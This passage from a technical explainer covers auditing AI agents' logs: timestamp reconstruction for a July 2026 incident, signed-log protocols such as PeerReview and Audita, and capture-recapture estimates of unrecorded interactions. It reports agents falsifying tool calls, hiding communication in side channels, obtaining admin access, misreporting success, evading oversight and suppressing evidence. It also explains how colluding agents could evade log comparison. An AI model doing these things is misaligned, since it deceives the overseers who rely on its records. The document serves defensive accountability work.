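t_k = t_a + (t_b − t_a)(k − a)/(b − a)

For example, if step 100 happened at 10:00 and step 140 at 10:20, the formula puts step 110 at 10:05. But if step 105 was a calculation that ran for 15 minutes, step 110 happened after 10:15, and the estimate is more than ten minutes early.

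To check the accuracy of their estimates, the investigators hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn, estimated it from its neighbours, and compared the estimate with the known time. The median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of errors were under about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes.

This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster. A hidden time usually had another known time nearby, but many ordinary actions did not. The worst error in the test was about nine hours. The investigators warn that estimates may also be hours off near the start or end of a transcript, or where known times are sparse.

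A small independent check gives a better idea of typical errors. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators' times were right to within a few seconds for the ten actions that already had a known time in the transcript, and to within a few minutes for the ten whose times they had estimated from known times before and after.

Even an error of 12 seconds would have been too large to match messages by time alone. The board averaged roughly nine ordinary messages a minute between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. By the formula for chance partners given earlier, a window of 12 seconds on either side would contain at least one unrelated message about 97% of the time. The investigators could trace messages because the text was long and distinctive. The reconstructed times were accurate enough to chart activity by the hour and to establish which of two events came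 first if they were well apart.

### What the tracing could not check

The agents also communicated outside the main board. About five hours before the first message there, some agents were already requesting discussion pages with invented names from a software hosting site, and Artifactory stored the names where others could read them. Agents also left text in the property fields of cache entries, and passed files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board contained at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues consider this plausible but did not check it carefully. They have no percentage for communication outside Artifactory, but their impression from searching the transcripts is that it was a small minority.

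OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for the board's name, and the tracing test then sampled messages from that same board. The test also could not reveal that an agent was missing if it communicated only through other channels, because its transcript would not be selected and its messages could not be sampled. The 93% figure therefore applies to activity on the main board, and coverage of everything the agents did could be lower.

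Some evidence suggests that the search missed relevant runs. The earlier set contained about 285 transcripts that showed signs of the intrusion, and the new search found 1,196. Together they came to about 1,300 different transcripts, so roughly 100 from the earlier set were missing from the new one. Some of those may have come from other dates or other tests. Others may belong to agents that took part in the attack without mentioning the board.

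The copy of the board may also be incomplete or altered, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a week after the period that the investigators studied. Agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory by 13 July, and by 19 July they had administrator access to the cluster of machines that ran it, which would have made it fairly easy to edit or delete messages. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the board significantly, since they found no successful deletion and the agents had little reason to delete anything. But they had no transcripts from the days after 13 July, when deletion would have been easiest. The tracing test would not have revealed a deleted message either, because the message would no longer have been among those the investigators sampled from.

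The investigators saw only one transcript and no messages from before 7 July, so they had almost nothing to compare for that period. The official scope of the investigation began on 26 June, when agents were already exchanging messages through Artifactory. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the server with a new one, which erased the agents' message board. The investigators therefore had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps.

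Tracing a message to a tool call shows that the transcript has an entry for that message, but other entries in the transcript may still be false. Agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. The investigators also relied on AI agents to run the searches, and they caught such agents making mistakes elsewhere in the analysis.

Both records came from OpenAI, and the investigators could not retrieve data from its systems themselves. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign that they weren't. The tracing test gives some protection against withheld transcripts. If OpenAI had withheld those of a few busy agents, the board would have contained messages that matched no transcript, as happened with the incomplete set in early August. The test would not have detected this if OpenAI had also withheld the messages. To rule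 that out, the investigators would have needed a copy of the board that OpenAI did not control.

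## What happens when a counterpart lies, stays silent or colludes?

When the second record is another agent's log, the investigator has to consider that this agent may be lying.

Suppose agent A's log should list every message it sends to agent B, and B's log should list every message it receives from A. The table shows four cases.

| Case | What happened | A's log | B's log | Result of the comparison |
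|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | A sent a message | Lists it | Lists it | The entries match |
| A omits | A sent a message | Lacks it | Lists it | B's entry has no partner |
| B fabricates | A sent nothing | Lacks it | Lists it | B's entry has no partner |
| Both omit | A sent a message | Lacks it | Lacks it | No mismatch |

The logs are identical whether A omits a real message or B fabricates one, so a rule that always blames A, or always blames B, will sometimes accuse an honest agent. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel call such disputes "he-said-she-said situations" in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*. Later events can sometimes settle these disputes, as with supplier B's quote in the lamp example, but a careful liar can invent a message that would have had no consequences even if it were real.

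If two agents both omit a message that one sent the other, their logs look the same as if it had never been sent. They can also both log an approval that nobody gave, and their entries will match as if it were real.

If B keeps no log at all, there is nothing to compare.

### How reliable agents are as witnesses

The harness usually writes the log, so a model often can't alter it to hide something. But agents in the July incident sometimes could. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, and the falsifications were all small in scale. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in an unintended way. They did extensive research on how to falsify, edit or delete parts of those transcripts.

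Some agents also joined experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. An investigator therefore can't count on an agent to betray its partners to help its own score.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, which gave them an unusually strong motive, but problems also occur in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions of programming agents. Severe cases of misrepresented success and of evading oversight each occurred in about 2% of the sessions. In some severe cases, an agent falsely claimed that a review agent had approved its work. The review agent's own log could expose such a fabricated interaction.

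Agents may also hide things on an organisation's behalf. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau and Fung (2026) put 16 models in a simulated company, and most chose to suppress evidence of fraud and harm in order to protect the company's profits.

An agent can also make a false entry without lying. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a fault in Claude Code, which condenses long sessions into summaries that later sessions treat as true. When a command timed out, the summary recorded its partial output as a confirmed result. An agent that relied on the summary could then repeat the error without knowing it was false.

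### Signing every message

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) presents a method that can tell an omission from a fabrication, designed for networks of computers whose owners may not trust one another. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (2021) describes it as, to its authors' knowledge, the first general way to add accountability to any system of this kind.

Each computer, or node, keeps a hash-chained log and has a private key for signing. Anyone can check its signatures, but only the holder of the key can make them. To make a signed commitment, a node signs an entry's number and fingerprint together. Because the fingerprint depends on every earlier entry, one signature commits the node to its whole log up to that entry.

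When A sends B a message, PeerReview takes these steps:

1. A adds a "sent" entry to its log.
2. A sends the message with the entry's number, the previous fingerprint and a signed commitment to the new entry.
3. B uses these to compute the fingerprint that A's entry should have. If A's signature doesn't fit, B discards the message.
4. B adds a "received" entry, which includes the evidence of A's signature, and returns an acknowledgement with a signed commitment to that entry.
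5. A checks B's commitment and keeps it.

Each party now holds the other's signature. If A later omits the message, B can produce A's commitment to it. If B invents a message from A, B has no commitment from A to put in the entry. Without A's acknowledgement, B also can't prove that it sent A a message. B can complain that A is ignoring the message, but B then has to hand the message over, and A can accept it.

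A dishonest node A might keep two logs, one to show B and another to show C. To prevent this, each node has witnesses, which are other nodes that check its log. B and every other honest node that communicates with A forward A's commitments to A's witnesses. From time to time, a witness takes the commitments with the lowest and highest entry numbers and asks A for all the entries between them. Those entries must form a single chain that agrees with every commitment A has signed. The witness also looks in A's log for commitments from other nodes and sends them to those nodes' witnesses, in case A withheld them to protect another node.

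The witness then replays the log by running a trusted copy of A's software on the logged inputs and checking that the outputs match those in the log.

A node can reach one of three verdicts about another:

- "Exposed" means that it has proof of misbehaviour, which any other node can verify.
- "Suspected" means that the other node has not acknowledged a message or answered a request for its log.
- "Trusted" means that neither applies.

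### What PeerReview guarantees

Haeberlen and colleagues call a node correct if it follows the protocol and faulty if it doesn't, whether through malice or malfunction. The guarantees cover two kinds of faulty node. A detectably ignorant node never acknowledges a message that a correct node sent it. A detectably faulty node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, either directly or through a chain of messages. If the chain starts with message m, the nodes that send the later messages are accomplices with respect to m.

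The completeness guarantee has two parts:

- Every correct node eventually suspects each detectably ignorant node, and does so forever.
- If a node is detectably faulty with respect to a message m, every correct node eventually exposes, or forever suspects, some faulty accomplice of that node with respect to m. The offender itself may fill this role.

The accuracy guarantee also has two parts:

- No correct node forever suspects another correct node.
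- No correct node ever exposes another correct node.

"Eventually" sets no deadline, and a correct node may be under suspicion for a while. The guarantees rest on six assumptions:

1. The software under audit is deterministic, so the same starting state and inputs always give the same outputs.
2. A message between correct nodes arrives if the sender repeats it often enough.
3. Nobody can find two different entries with the same fingerprint, or work back from a fingerprint to an entry.
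4. Each node has a key tied to a unique identity, and faulty nodes can't forge a correct node's signature.
5. Every node has a reference copy of the other nodes' software, which can start from a saved state.
6. For each node, either the node itself or at least one of its witnesses is correct.

If a node and all its witnesses are faulty, PeerReview may miss what the node does, but it still won't expose a correct node as faulty. If agents shared a key, as many of OpenAI's agents shared a credential, the fourth assumption would fail because their signatures would identify only the group.

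### A deleted entry

Suppose the agents in the lamp example use PeerReview, and the planner wants to hide supplier B's quote. When the quote arrives, the planner logs it as entry 17 and sends the researcher a signed commitment to that entry. The researcher forwards the commitment to the planner's witnesses.

The planner then deletes the entry, renumbers the later ones and recomputes their fingerprints. Its next messages carry commitments to the edited log, up to entry 25. A witness asks for entries 10 to 25, and the planner returns the edited version. Entries 10 and 25 match the planner's commitments. But entry 17 is now the order to the buyer, and its fingerprint differs from the one the planner signed for the researcher. The planner's signatures contradict each other, so the witness can expose the planner without trusting the researcher.

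PeerReview also deals with entries that were never written. A harness that doesn't log an incoming message has no entry to commit to, so it can't properly acknowledge the message. If it signs a commitment anyway, it won't be able to produce the entry later. This covers only messages between nodes. The refused tool calls missing from SWE-agent's logs passed between the harness and the model, so PeerReview would cover them only if the model provider took part as a node.

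Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on three nodes that told the same lie. A user of a shared email system stored an item on the nodes and went offline. Ten seconds later, another user asked for the item, and all three nodes replied that it didn't exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply, although the two users were never online at the same time. Telling the same lie didn't protect the nodes, because they had accepted the item from an honest user.

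### A refusal to answer

If the buyer never acknowledges the order, the planner can't prove that the buyer received it. The planner sends the order to the buyer's witnesses, which forward it to the buyer and wait for an acknowledgment. If the buyer still doesn't respond, the witnesses suspect it, and other nodes do too when they collect the evidence. The buyer may only have been offline, so the suspicion ends if it acknowledges the order.

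Waiting longer can't prove this suspicion, because a slow or broken network would look the same. The honest nodes can refuse to deal with the buyer until it answers, which gives it a reason to respond. In another test, 100 computers passed a data stream to one another, and one of them tried to avoid doing its share. When it forwarded data only after a challenge, it still received most of the stream but sent more traffic than it would have by cooperating. When it refused to forward anything, the others cut it off.

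A node that refuses to share its log also avoids exposure, but it remains under suspicion. Haeberlen and colleagues expect nodes to delete log entries after some months, and a suspected node may then become trusted again. They suggest that a person occasionally look for nodes that have been under suspicion for a long time and withdraw their keys.

Later work addresses selectively silent nodes (*Vigil*, 2026) and accountability among selfish nodes (*FullReview*, Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014). Selfish nodes may neglect work the method depends on, such as forwarding commitments, because it mostly benefits others.

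### A private exchange

Suppose supplier B quoted £310, but the researcher privately tells the buyer to pay £350. Neither agent signs anything that an honest party could later produce as evidence, and neither logs the message, so comparing their logs won't reveal it.

The payment goes through the honest payment API, which records £350. The buyer's log contains an order for £310 and a payment of £350. In PeerReview, a witness that replayed the log would get a payment of £310 and would expose the buyer, but it would have no evidence against the researcher. This is why the completeness guarantee is only that at least one faulty accomplice will be caught.

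If the private message had not changed anything an honest party received, PeerReview could not have exposed anyone. Haeberlen and colleagues consider such faults of little practical importance, because the faulty nodes behave correctly towards everyone else. That is reasonable for a file server but less reassuring for AI agents, because an investigator may want to know that two agents discussed a forbidden action even if they never carried it out.

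### Why replay does not work for most language models

Replay requires deterministic software. Haeberlen and colleagues could make ordinary programs deterministic by recording details such as the starting value of a random number generator or the time of each event. Language models are harder to make deterministic because they usually choose their words partly at random.

Even without that randomness, a model can give different outputs for the same input. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) explains that a server handling several requests together may do the arithmetic in a different order, which changes the rounding. Du and Chen could reproduce outputs exactly only by fixing the model and its settings and running one request at a time on an otherwise idle server. A company that rents a model from a provider usually can't arrange this. If a witness replayed an honest agent's log on a rented model,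 the outputs could differ and the witness would expose the agent, violating PeerReview's guarantee that honest agents are never exposed.

A witness could instead replay only the harness, using the model's logged replies as inputs. This might reveal that the harness had mishandled a reply, but the witness would need the provider's copy to tell whether a logged reply was false.

The check for missing messages doesn't have this problem because it never runs the agent's software. It compares entry numbers, fingerprints and signatures, which stay the same however unpredictable the model is. Haeberlen and colleagues treat the secure record as a separate component that can be useful without replay. Their example is a disputed election, in which a court could inspect the record.

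Without replay, witnesses can still expose an agent that deletes entries or keeps two logs, and suspect one that won't answer. But they can no longer show that an agent with a complete log broke the rules, unless somebody writes those rules down. In the £350 payment example, a simple rule would be that the buyer must pay the amount in the order.

### How *Audita* finds missing messages

Du and Chen apply these ideas to groups of AI agents and robots. They cite PeerReview and CSAR, a 2009 technique for making randomised systems accountable. They mainly want to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong, but to do that they first need a record whose gaps are visible.

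Every message in Audita carries its author's signature and the fingerprints of the earlier messages that the author acted on. A recorder stores the messages with their delivery receipts. At regular intervals, it signs and publishes a single fingerprint of all the messages from that period, so every party can check that the record hasn't changed.

References between messages help reveal omissions. When the planner orders lamps from supplier B, its order has to cite the fingerprint of the supplier's quote. If the quote is missing from the record, the citation still shows that it existed. Audita lists a message as missing if another message or a receipt refers to it but the record doesn't contain it.

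A dishonest author can leave out a citation, and then only the receipt may show that the message existed. If there is no receipt and the recorder never stored the message, Audita cannot list it.

Du and Chen tested 450 deletions in simulated incidents. Audita flagged every one and named the author of the missing message. It also gave a range for each party's responsibility, which widened after a deletion but always contained the true value. Du and Chen also inserted forged messages into the signed record and into an unsigned copy. The forgeries changed nothing in the signed record, but they made an innocent party look responsible in all 450 attempts on the unsigned copy.

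These results assume that investigators can replay the system exactly, that all influence between the parties passes through the recorder, and that nobody steals a key. The second assumption matters most for finding missing interactions. Du and Chen tested it by moving 31% of the coordination to channels that the recorder didn't cover. Audita then failed to detect part of the responsibility, 0.157 on their scale, but it didn't wrongly assign responsibility to anyone.

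A group of dishonest agents can also mislead an investigator about causes even when every signature is valid. One of them can decide to issue a harmful command only if an innocent agent has sent a particular message, and then cite that message, which makes it a real cause of the harm. Du and Chen ran two attacks of this general kind in 600 simulated incidents, and each time the innocent agent became a full cause of the harm. Audita never found the innocent agent at fault, because that agent had broken none of its duties.

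The quantitative evidence comes from simulations and from language models solving school mathematics problems. Du and Chen have not tested the system on physical robots or on agents in commercial use.

### What the signatures and witnesses cost

PeerReview adds work to every message, even without witnesses. According to *CFT-Forensics* (2023), which compares its own overhead with PeerReview's, the sender adds a fingerprint and a signature, the receiver returns another fingerprint and signature, and both store a copy of the message.

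Signing adds little delay for AI agents. In Haeberlen and colleagues' test, a request that did nothing took an average of 0.08 milliseconds on an ordinary file server and 1.6 milliseconds with PeerReview. Language models often take seconds to reply, so users wouldn't notice the difference.

Using five witnesses per node raised average traffic in the email system from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Part of this traffic grows with the square of the number of witnesses, because the witnesses of one node send commitments to the witnesses of another. Five witnesses on each side can mean 25 transfers, and ten can mean 100.

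The number of witnesses depends on how many nodes might be faulty. If a share φ of N nodes is faulty, a node needs φN witnesses to be certain that it or one of them is correct. With 1,200 agents of which 10% are faulty, that is 120 witnesses each, and up to 14,400 transfers between two sets of witnesses. Far fewer are enough if the investigator accepts a small probability P that some node has only faulty witnesses. The number needed, rounded up, is then:

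ψ = ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ

For P = 0.1%, this gives 7 witnesses, or 49 transfers. The number of witnesses rises to 12 if 30% of the agents are faulty, and to 26 if 700 of the 1,200 are faulty (the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face).

The formula requires an upper limit on φ, which is hard to justify when most of the agents run on the same model. Whatever leads one agent to misbehave may lead nearly all of them to misbehave. Ordinary programs run by an organisation that doesn't control the agents would be safer witnesses. They would only have to check signatures and fingerprints, which doesn't require a language model.

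Later designs are meant to reduce the overhead. In PeerReview, a receiver forwards evidence of each message to the sender's witnesses so they can check that the message appears in the sender's log. *TNIC* (2025) rebuilds PeerReview around a trusted network card that authenticates messages in hardware, but it still assumes that each node or one of its witnesses is correct. *CFT-Forensics* uses a separate auditor and is tailored to Raft and Paxos, two protocols that keep copies of data consistent. Its lower overhead may not carry over to agents that exchange messages freely.

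### The signatures on the agents' message board

On the morning of 13 July, one agent on the improvised message board suspected that a message was forged, since anyone could post under any name. Another agent then posted a public key and a signed message. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had posted keys and the board contained 429 signed messages, about 0.7% of its roughly 63,000 ordinary messages.

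A valid signature shows that whoever held the private key signed that exact text, but not that the text is true. If two messages carry valid signatures from the same key, an investigator can attribute them to the same holder much more confidently than if they only shared a name.

A signature also doesn't show which agent held the key. The agents had no trusted list linking keys to identities, so they had to accept each key the first time they saw it. An impostor could have posted a key under another agent's name, and one agent could have used several keys. Some agents checked signatures, but at least one acted on a message because it was marked as signed, without checking the signature.

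The signatures do little to help find missing messages. Each covered a single message rather than the signer's whole log, and there was no system of signed acknowledgements. Deleting one of the 429 signed messages would have left the signatures on the other 428 valid. A signed message could reveal a gap in its author's transcript only if the investigator could link the key to a particular agent. The investigators never found the reasoning of the agent that signed first.

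## Can anyone count the interactions that no log recorded?

Comparing logs can reveal a missing entry only if at least one log recorded the interaction. If none did, an investigator may still be able to estimate how many such interactions took place, because the overlap between two logs gives some indication of how many are missing from both. Statisticians have long used this method to estimate how many births and deaths went unregistered.

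### Counterparts that keep no log

An agent may deal with another agent that its organisation doesn't know about. For example, an employee might start an agent on a laptop with a personal account, and nobody would collect that agent's log. An outside service may keep a log but refuse to share it. Nian and colleagues point out that when a system spans several companies, each may hold only part of the record. Agents can also use a channel that nobody thought to monitor, as they did with OpenAI's package server in July 2026.

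When a registered agent sends a message to an unregistered one, the message appears in the sender's log if that log works, but the investigator has nothing to check it against. Such entries belong in a separate group, because counting them as mismatches would make the sender's log look unreliable. If the sender's log lacks the message, there may be no record of it at all.

The names in the logs can suggest that unregistered agents exist. If an organisation has registered 40 agents and their logs contain 45 names, the investigator has five names to look into. Some may be second names for registered agents. Unregistered agents that deal only with one another won't appear in these logs at all.

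Even registered agents' logs cover their dealings with one another unevenly. Wang and colleagues compare 16 studies of how to log agents' activity, and describe five methods that record traffic between agents or between parts of a system. One of these, ReDel, records the messages among agents that create further agents as they work. Another puts a shared gateway between agents and outside tools, and keeps an identifier for each task that one agent hands to another. Wang and colleagues explain that entries at both ends of an exchange aren't enough without a record of who took part and how they were connected. Methods that observe agents from outside can cover activity that the agents' own software doesn't log, but they capture less about what each agent was doing. Only a few methods combine outside observation with logging by the agents' own software.

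Wang and colleagues also warn that later analysis can't faithfully recover evidence that nobody captured during the run. This applies to the contents of missing interactions, which nobody can infer from an estimate of how many there were.

### Why honest logs miss the same interactions

Two agents on the same harness share its faults, so the logs of two agents on SWE-agent will both omit the tool calls it refuses. Agents on different harnesses may still share a logging library. Two of the open-source tools in Wang and colleagues' survey, OpenInference and OpenLLMetry, build on OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard with its own software libraries. A common library makes logs easier to match, but a fault in it could remove the same kind of entry from the logs of unrelated companies.

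Two logs can also miss the same interactions because their systems follow the same rule. If both systems delete entries after 30 days, an investigator who arrives on day 31 finds the same gap in each log. Sampling entries by the same rule also leaves the same gaps.

Software from two different companies may also define an event the same way. Suppose both harnesses log a task only when it is complete. If one agent asks another to pay a supplier, and the second agent crashes just after making the payment, neither log will contain the request.

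Two logs that pass through the same collector may lose the same entries, and comparing them won't reveal those losses. Suppose two agents exchange 1,000 messages at a steady rate over ten hours. For six minutes of every hour, the collector that stores both logs is overloaded and discards everything it receives. Each log then lacks the same 100 messages, and the other 900 match perfectly. If the collector had instead dropped a random tenth of all entries, about 10 messages would be missing from both logs, and about 180 would be missing from just one, where a comparison would find them. An investigator should find out whether both logs came through the same collector before taking a perfect match as reassurance.

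### Estimating the total from two logs

Suppose log A contains 900 interactions, log B contains 800, and 750 of these are in both. Log A therefore contains 750 of B's 800, or 93.75%. If A also caught 93.75% of everything that took place, its 900 entries imply a total of 960. In general, with n₁ and n₂ for the number of entries in each log and m for the number in both:

N = n₁n₂ / m = 900 × 800 / 750 = 960

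The two logs together contain 900 + 800 − 750 = 950 different interactions, so about 10 are missing from both.

This is the simplest form of capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals by catching, marking and releasing some, then checking how many of the next catch have marks. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) traces the two-list formula to Petersen in 1896. Sekar and Deming (1949), in *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates*, applied it to births and deaths in part of India where registration was incomplete, comparing the registrar's list with a house-to-house survey. Their version of the formula gives the number missing from both lists directly, by multiplying the number found only in the first list by the number found only in the second and dividing by the number in both. In the example, that is 150 × 50 / 750 = 10.

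The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- The logs are independent, so an interaction's absence from one doesn't make its absence from the other more or less likely.
- The investigator has matched the entries correctly.
- Both logs cover the same closed set of interactions, with the same start and end.
- Within each log, every interaction had the same chance of being recorded.

*Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) lists all of these except correct matching as standard assumptions of the method. The logs don't have to be equally thorough.

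Rumford's *Use of the Chandrasekar-Deming Technique in the Liberian Fertility Survey* describes a survey in which a local registrar visited each household every month and a supervisor visited every six months. In one district, between May and October 1969, 196 migrations appeared in both sets of records, 486 only in the registrars', and 147 only in the supervisors'. The formula gives 486 × 147 / 196, or about 365 migrations that both missed, compared with 829 that at least one found. Rumford wrote that this figure might be true but "could hardly be published".

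Rumford objected that the registrars had an unfair advantage because they visited more often and carried a list of each household's members. The formula allows one list to be more complete than the other. A more serious problem is that some migrations were harder to record than others. When a whole family left, for example, the supervisor might find nobody to interview.

Some evidence suggests that many migrations really were missing from both lists. By comparing household sizes, the survey's editors found 149 that neither the registrars nor the supervisors had recorded. For example, if the registrar had listed five people in a house and the supervisor six, but neither had recorded an arrival, somebody went back to check.

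### When the logs are not independent

In the example, log A contains 750 of the 800 interactions in log B and lacks the other 50, a ratio of 15 to 1. Log A also contains 150 interactions that B lacks. If the logs are independent, the same ratio must hold for all the interactions that B lacks, so 10 interactions are missing from both logs.

Suppose instead that A tends to miss what B misses, and the odds for those interactions are only 3 to 1. Then x is 50. The ratio between the two odds, here 15 / 3 = 5, is called the odds ratio, θ:

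missing from both = θ × 150 × 50 / 750 = 10θ

| Odds ratio θ | Missing from both logs | Total interactions | Share missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 955 | 0.5% |
| 1 (independent) | 10 | 960 | 1% |
| 2 | 20 | 970 | 2% |
| 5 | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 20 | 200 | 1,150 | 17% |

Every row is consistent with logs of 900 and 800 entries that have 750 in common, so we can't determine the odds ratio θ from the two logs alone. The usual 95% interval for the number missing from both, roughly 3 to 17, assumes the logs are independent and allows only for chance. An odds ratio of 2 is enough to put the estimate outside that interval.

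When θ goes from 1 to 5, the number of interactions missing from both logs rises fivefold, but the total rises by only 4%. The method is therefore better suited to measuring how busy a system was than to counting the interactions it failed to record.

The causes of shared gaps described above all make θ greater than 1, so the formula gives too low a figure. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) says this is also common in human rights work. It recalculates the total for several odds ratios to see how much the answer depends on the assumption, and an investigator could do the same with agents' logs.

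The odds ratio can also be less than 1. If a system writes to a backup log only when its main log fails, an interaction missing from one is especially likely to be in the other. The overlap is then small, and the estimate is far too high.

Logs can be dependent even if they share no software, because some interactions are harder to record than others. In the next table, two logs record each kind of interaction independently. Each log records 95% of tool calls but only half of the messages between agents.

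| Kind | Took place | In log A | In log B | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 800 | 760 | 760 | 722 | 800 |
| Messages | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Both kinds together | 1,000 | 860 | 860 | 772 | 958 |

The two logs together contain 948 different interactions. If the investigator combines the two kinds of interaction, the formula gives an estimate of 10 missing from both logs, but the actual number is 52. Estimating each kind separately and adding the results gives the correct total.

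When logs aren't independent, a common remedy is to group similar interactions and make a separate estimate for each group. *drpop* (2021), which presents software for these estimates, gives the example of lists that are independent within each location but not across a whole country. An investigator could group interactions by type, harness, hour and length, but would have to know which differences matter, and very small groups may have too few matches for a useful estimate.

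### Errors in matching

The formula divides by the number of matches, so matching errors can seriously distort the result. Suppose the logs in the first example share 750 interactions, but garbled identifiers cause the investigator to miss 30 of them. The estimated total is then 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000, and the estimated number missing from both logs doubles from 10 to 20. Each missed match also makes one interaction look like two, so the logs appear to contain 980 different interactions rather than 950.

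False matches have the opposite effect. If the investigator wrongly pairs 30 entries in one log with 30 in the other, the estimated total falls to 923, and only about 3 interactions appear to be missing from both. The true total can't be that low, because the two logs together record 950 different interactions.

The estimate also rises when the logs contain entries that don't belong in the set, such as invented messages, retries and anything outside the period that both logs cover. Rumford found that the most common false entry in the Liberian survey was an event from before the survey began. The survey's staff could remove most of these by checking them against the first list of each household's members. An investigator can likewise check entries against a list of the files, messages and open tasks that existed when a run started.

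### What a third log adds

Suppose θ is 5, so 50 interactions are missing from both A and B. The investigator obtains a third log, C, which is independent of the other two and contains 60% of the interactions. The table shows how C's entries would overlap with those in A and B.

| | In both A and B | In A only | In B only | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In log C | 450 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Not in log C | 300 | 60 | 20 | unknown |

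Log C contains 30 interactions that A and B both lack, so the original estimate of 10 was too low. C also contains 60% of the interactions in A or B (570 of 950). If it contains the same share of the interactions that A and B both lack, there are 50 of those, and 20 are missing from all three logs.

The third log also makes it possible to measure the odds ratio between A and B. Among the interactions in C, it is (450 × 30) / (90 × 30) = 5. If the ratio is the same among interactions that C lacks, the number missing from all three logs is:

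5 × 60 × 20 / 300 = 20

This is a simple case of a log-linear model, which *drpop* credits to Fienberg in 1972. It allows each pair of logs to be dependent, but it assumes that the dependence between two of them is the same whether or not the third contains the interaction. Nobody can test this assumption from the three logs, because the test requires the unknown number of interactions missing from all three. If the odds ratio in the bottom row were 10, the answer would be 40.

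Other methods use different assumptions. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) estimates the total from three samples by assuming that two particular ones are independent. That assumption may be easier to defend for agents' logs if, for example, a harness wrote one of the two logs and an outside payment company wrote the other. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that the log-linear assumption becomes harder to interpret with more than three lists, and warns that no method can recover the total if the lists are "irreparably dependent".

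Adding a third log can make the estimate worse if it misses the same interactions as the others. Suppose C received its entries through the same collector as A. It would then contain none of the interactions that A lacks, and the formula would give an estimate of zero interactions missing from all three logs. An investigator could easily mistake this for confirmation that the logs are complete.

### Interactions with no chance of being recorded

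The estimates apply only to interactions that could have appeared in the logs being compared. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 interactions in the example, the agents exchanged 200 messages through a channel that none of the three logs covers. Every number in the table would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 20. A fourth or fifth log would help only if it covered that channel.

Changes in files, accounts or stock can sometimes reveal these interactions, much as household sizes revealed unrecorded migrations in Liberia. Suppose an account held £5,000 before a run and £4,210 afterwards, and the logs contain payments of £240 and £310. Those payments explain £550 of the £790 difference, so £240 left the account without an entry in any log. The investigator can't tell from the balances whether this was one payment or several. This method also can't detect messages that leave no lasting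 change.

It also helps to look for unrecorded routes before the agents start. Nian and colleagues describe how a scan of an agent's code could reveal, for example, that a program for sending email writes no log entry when it runs. A scan can't show how often agents will use that route, but it lets the organisation add logging before they start.

### Making the gaps less alike

An organisation can reduce dependence between its logs by having different software write each one and by recording interactions at different points. For messages between agents, the sender's harness could write one log and the queue that delivers the messages could write another. The logs should also have separate collectors and different rules for deleting entries. They can share a message identifier, which makes entries easy to match, as long as each log also records messages that lack one. Otherwise the logs could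 miss the same messages.

The Liberian survey took similar precautions with people. Supervisors didn't have the registrars' records, so they couldn't copy them. Registrars earned $1 for each birth or death they recorded, while supervisors earned $1 only for those the registrar had missed. A referee checked every disagreement with the household. Investigators of agents can take an equivalent precaution by comparing the logs before anyone uses one to fill gaps in another, because copied entries would make the overlap look larger than it was.

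A random sample offers stronger protection. The formula still works when one log is more likely to record some interactions than others, provided that the other log has the same chance of recording every interaction, regardless of what the first contains. Suppose a monitor on the queue records 100 of the 1,000 messages at random, and the agents' log contains 900 messages, including 90 of those 100. The estimated total is 900 / 0.9 = 1,000, even if the agents' log mostly misses short messages or those sent at busy times. With such a small sample, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 950 to 1,090. The sample also covers only messages that pass through the queue.

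### Planting test interactions

The number of interactions missing from every log is unknown, but an organisation can create some interactions itself and check how many appear. Suppose it sends 500 test messages among the agents and finds 450 in log A, 400 in log B and 375 in both. Together, the logs contain 475 of the messages, so 25 are missing from both. Log A missed 10% of the test messages and log B missed 20%, so if the logs were independent, only about 2% of the 500, or 10, would be missing from both. The odds ratio is (375 × 25) / (75 × 25) = 5, which the organisation could not have calculated from the two logs alone.

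The result also gives a direct estimate of how many real interactions are missing from both logs. If that share is 5% too, the 950 interactions that appear in at least one log are the other 95%, so 50 are missing. With 500 test messages, the 95% interval for the number missing is roughly 34 to 75. With only 20 test messages, one missing from both logs would also be 5%, but the true share could be from 1% to 24%. Even if each of 300 test messages appeared in at least one log, about 1% of real interactions could still be missing from both.

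The test messages need to resemble real traffic. If real messages range from one word to several pages, 500 medium-length tests won't show whether the logs miss the shortest and longest. The tests should also run at busy times, because a collector that loses entries under heavy load may work perfectly when traffic is light. The tests' identifiers should look ordinary to the logging software, and the investigator should keep a separate list of the tests so that they can be left out of the final count. Testing payments or emails requires dedicated accounts and addresses.

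A check may do worse on real omissions than on planted ones, as Dai and colleagues' check did with SWE-agent. Planted interactions test only the routes and types that somebody thought to include. For example, nobody will plant a message in a package server without knowing that agents can leave messages there. Tests also measure accidental loss better than deliberate concealment. An agent or operator that recognises a test could log it correctly and still omit other interactions, and two agents that agree to hide a message have no reason to hide the test messages.

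### Attributing text when no logs survive

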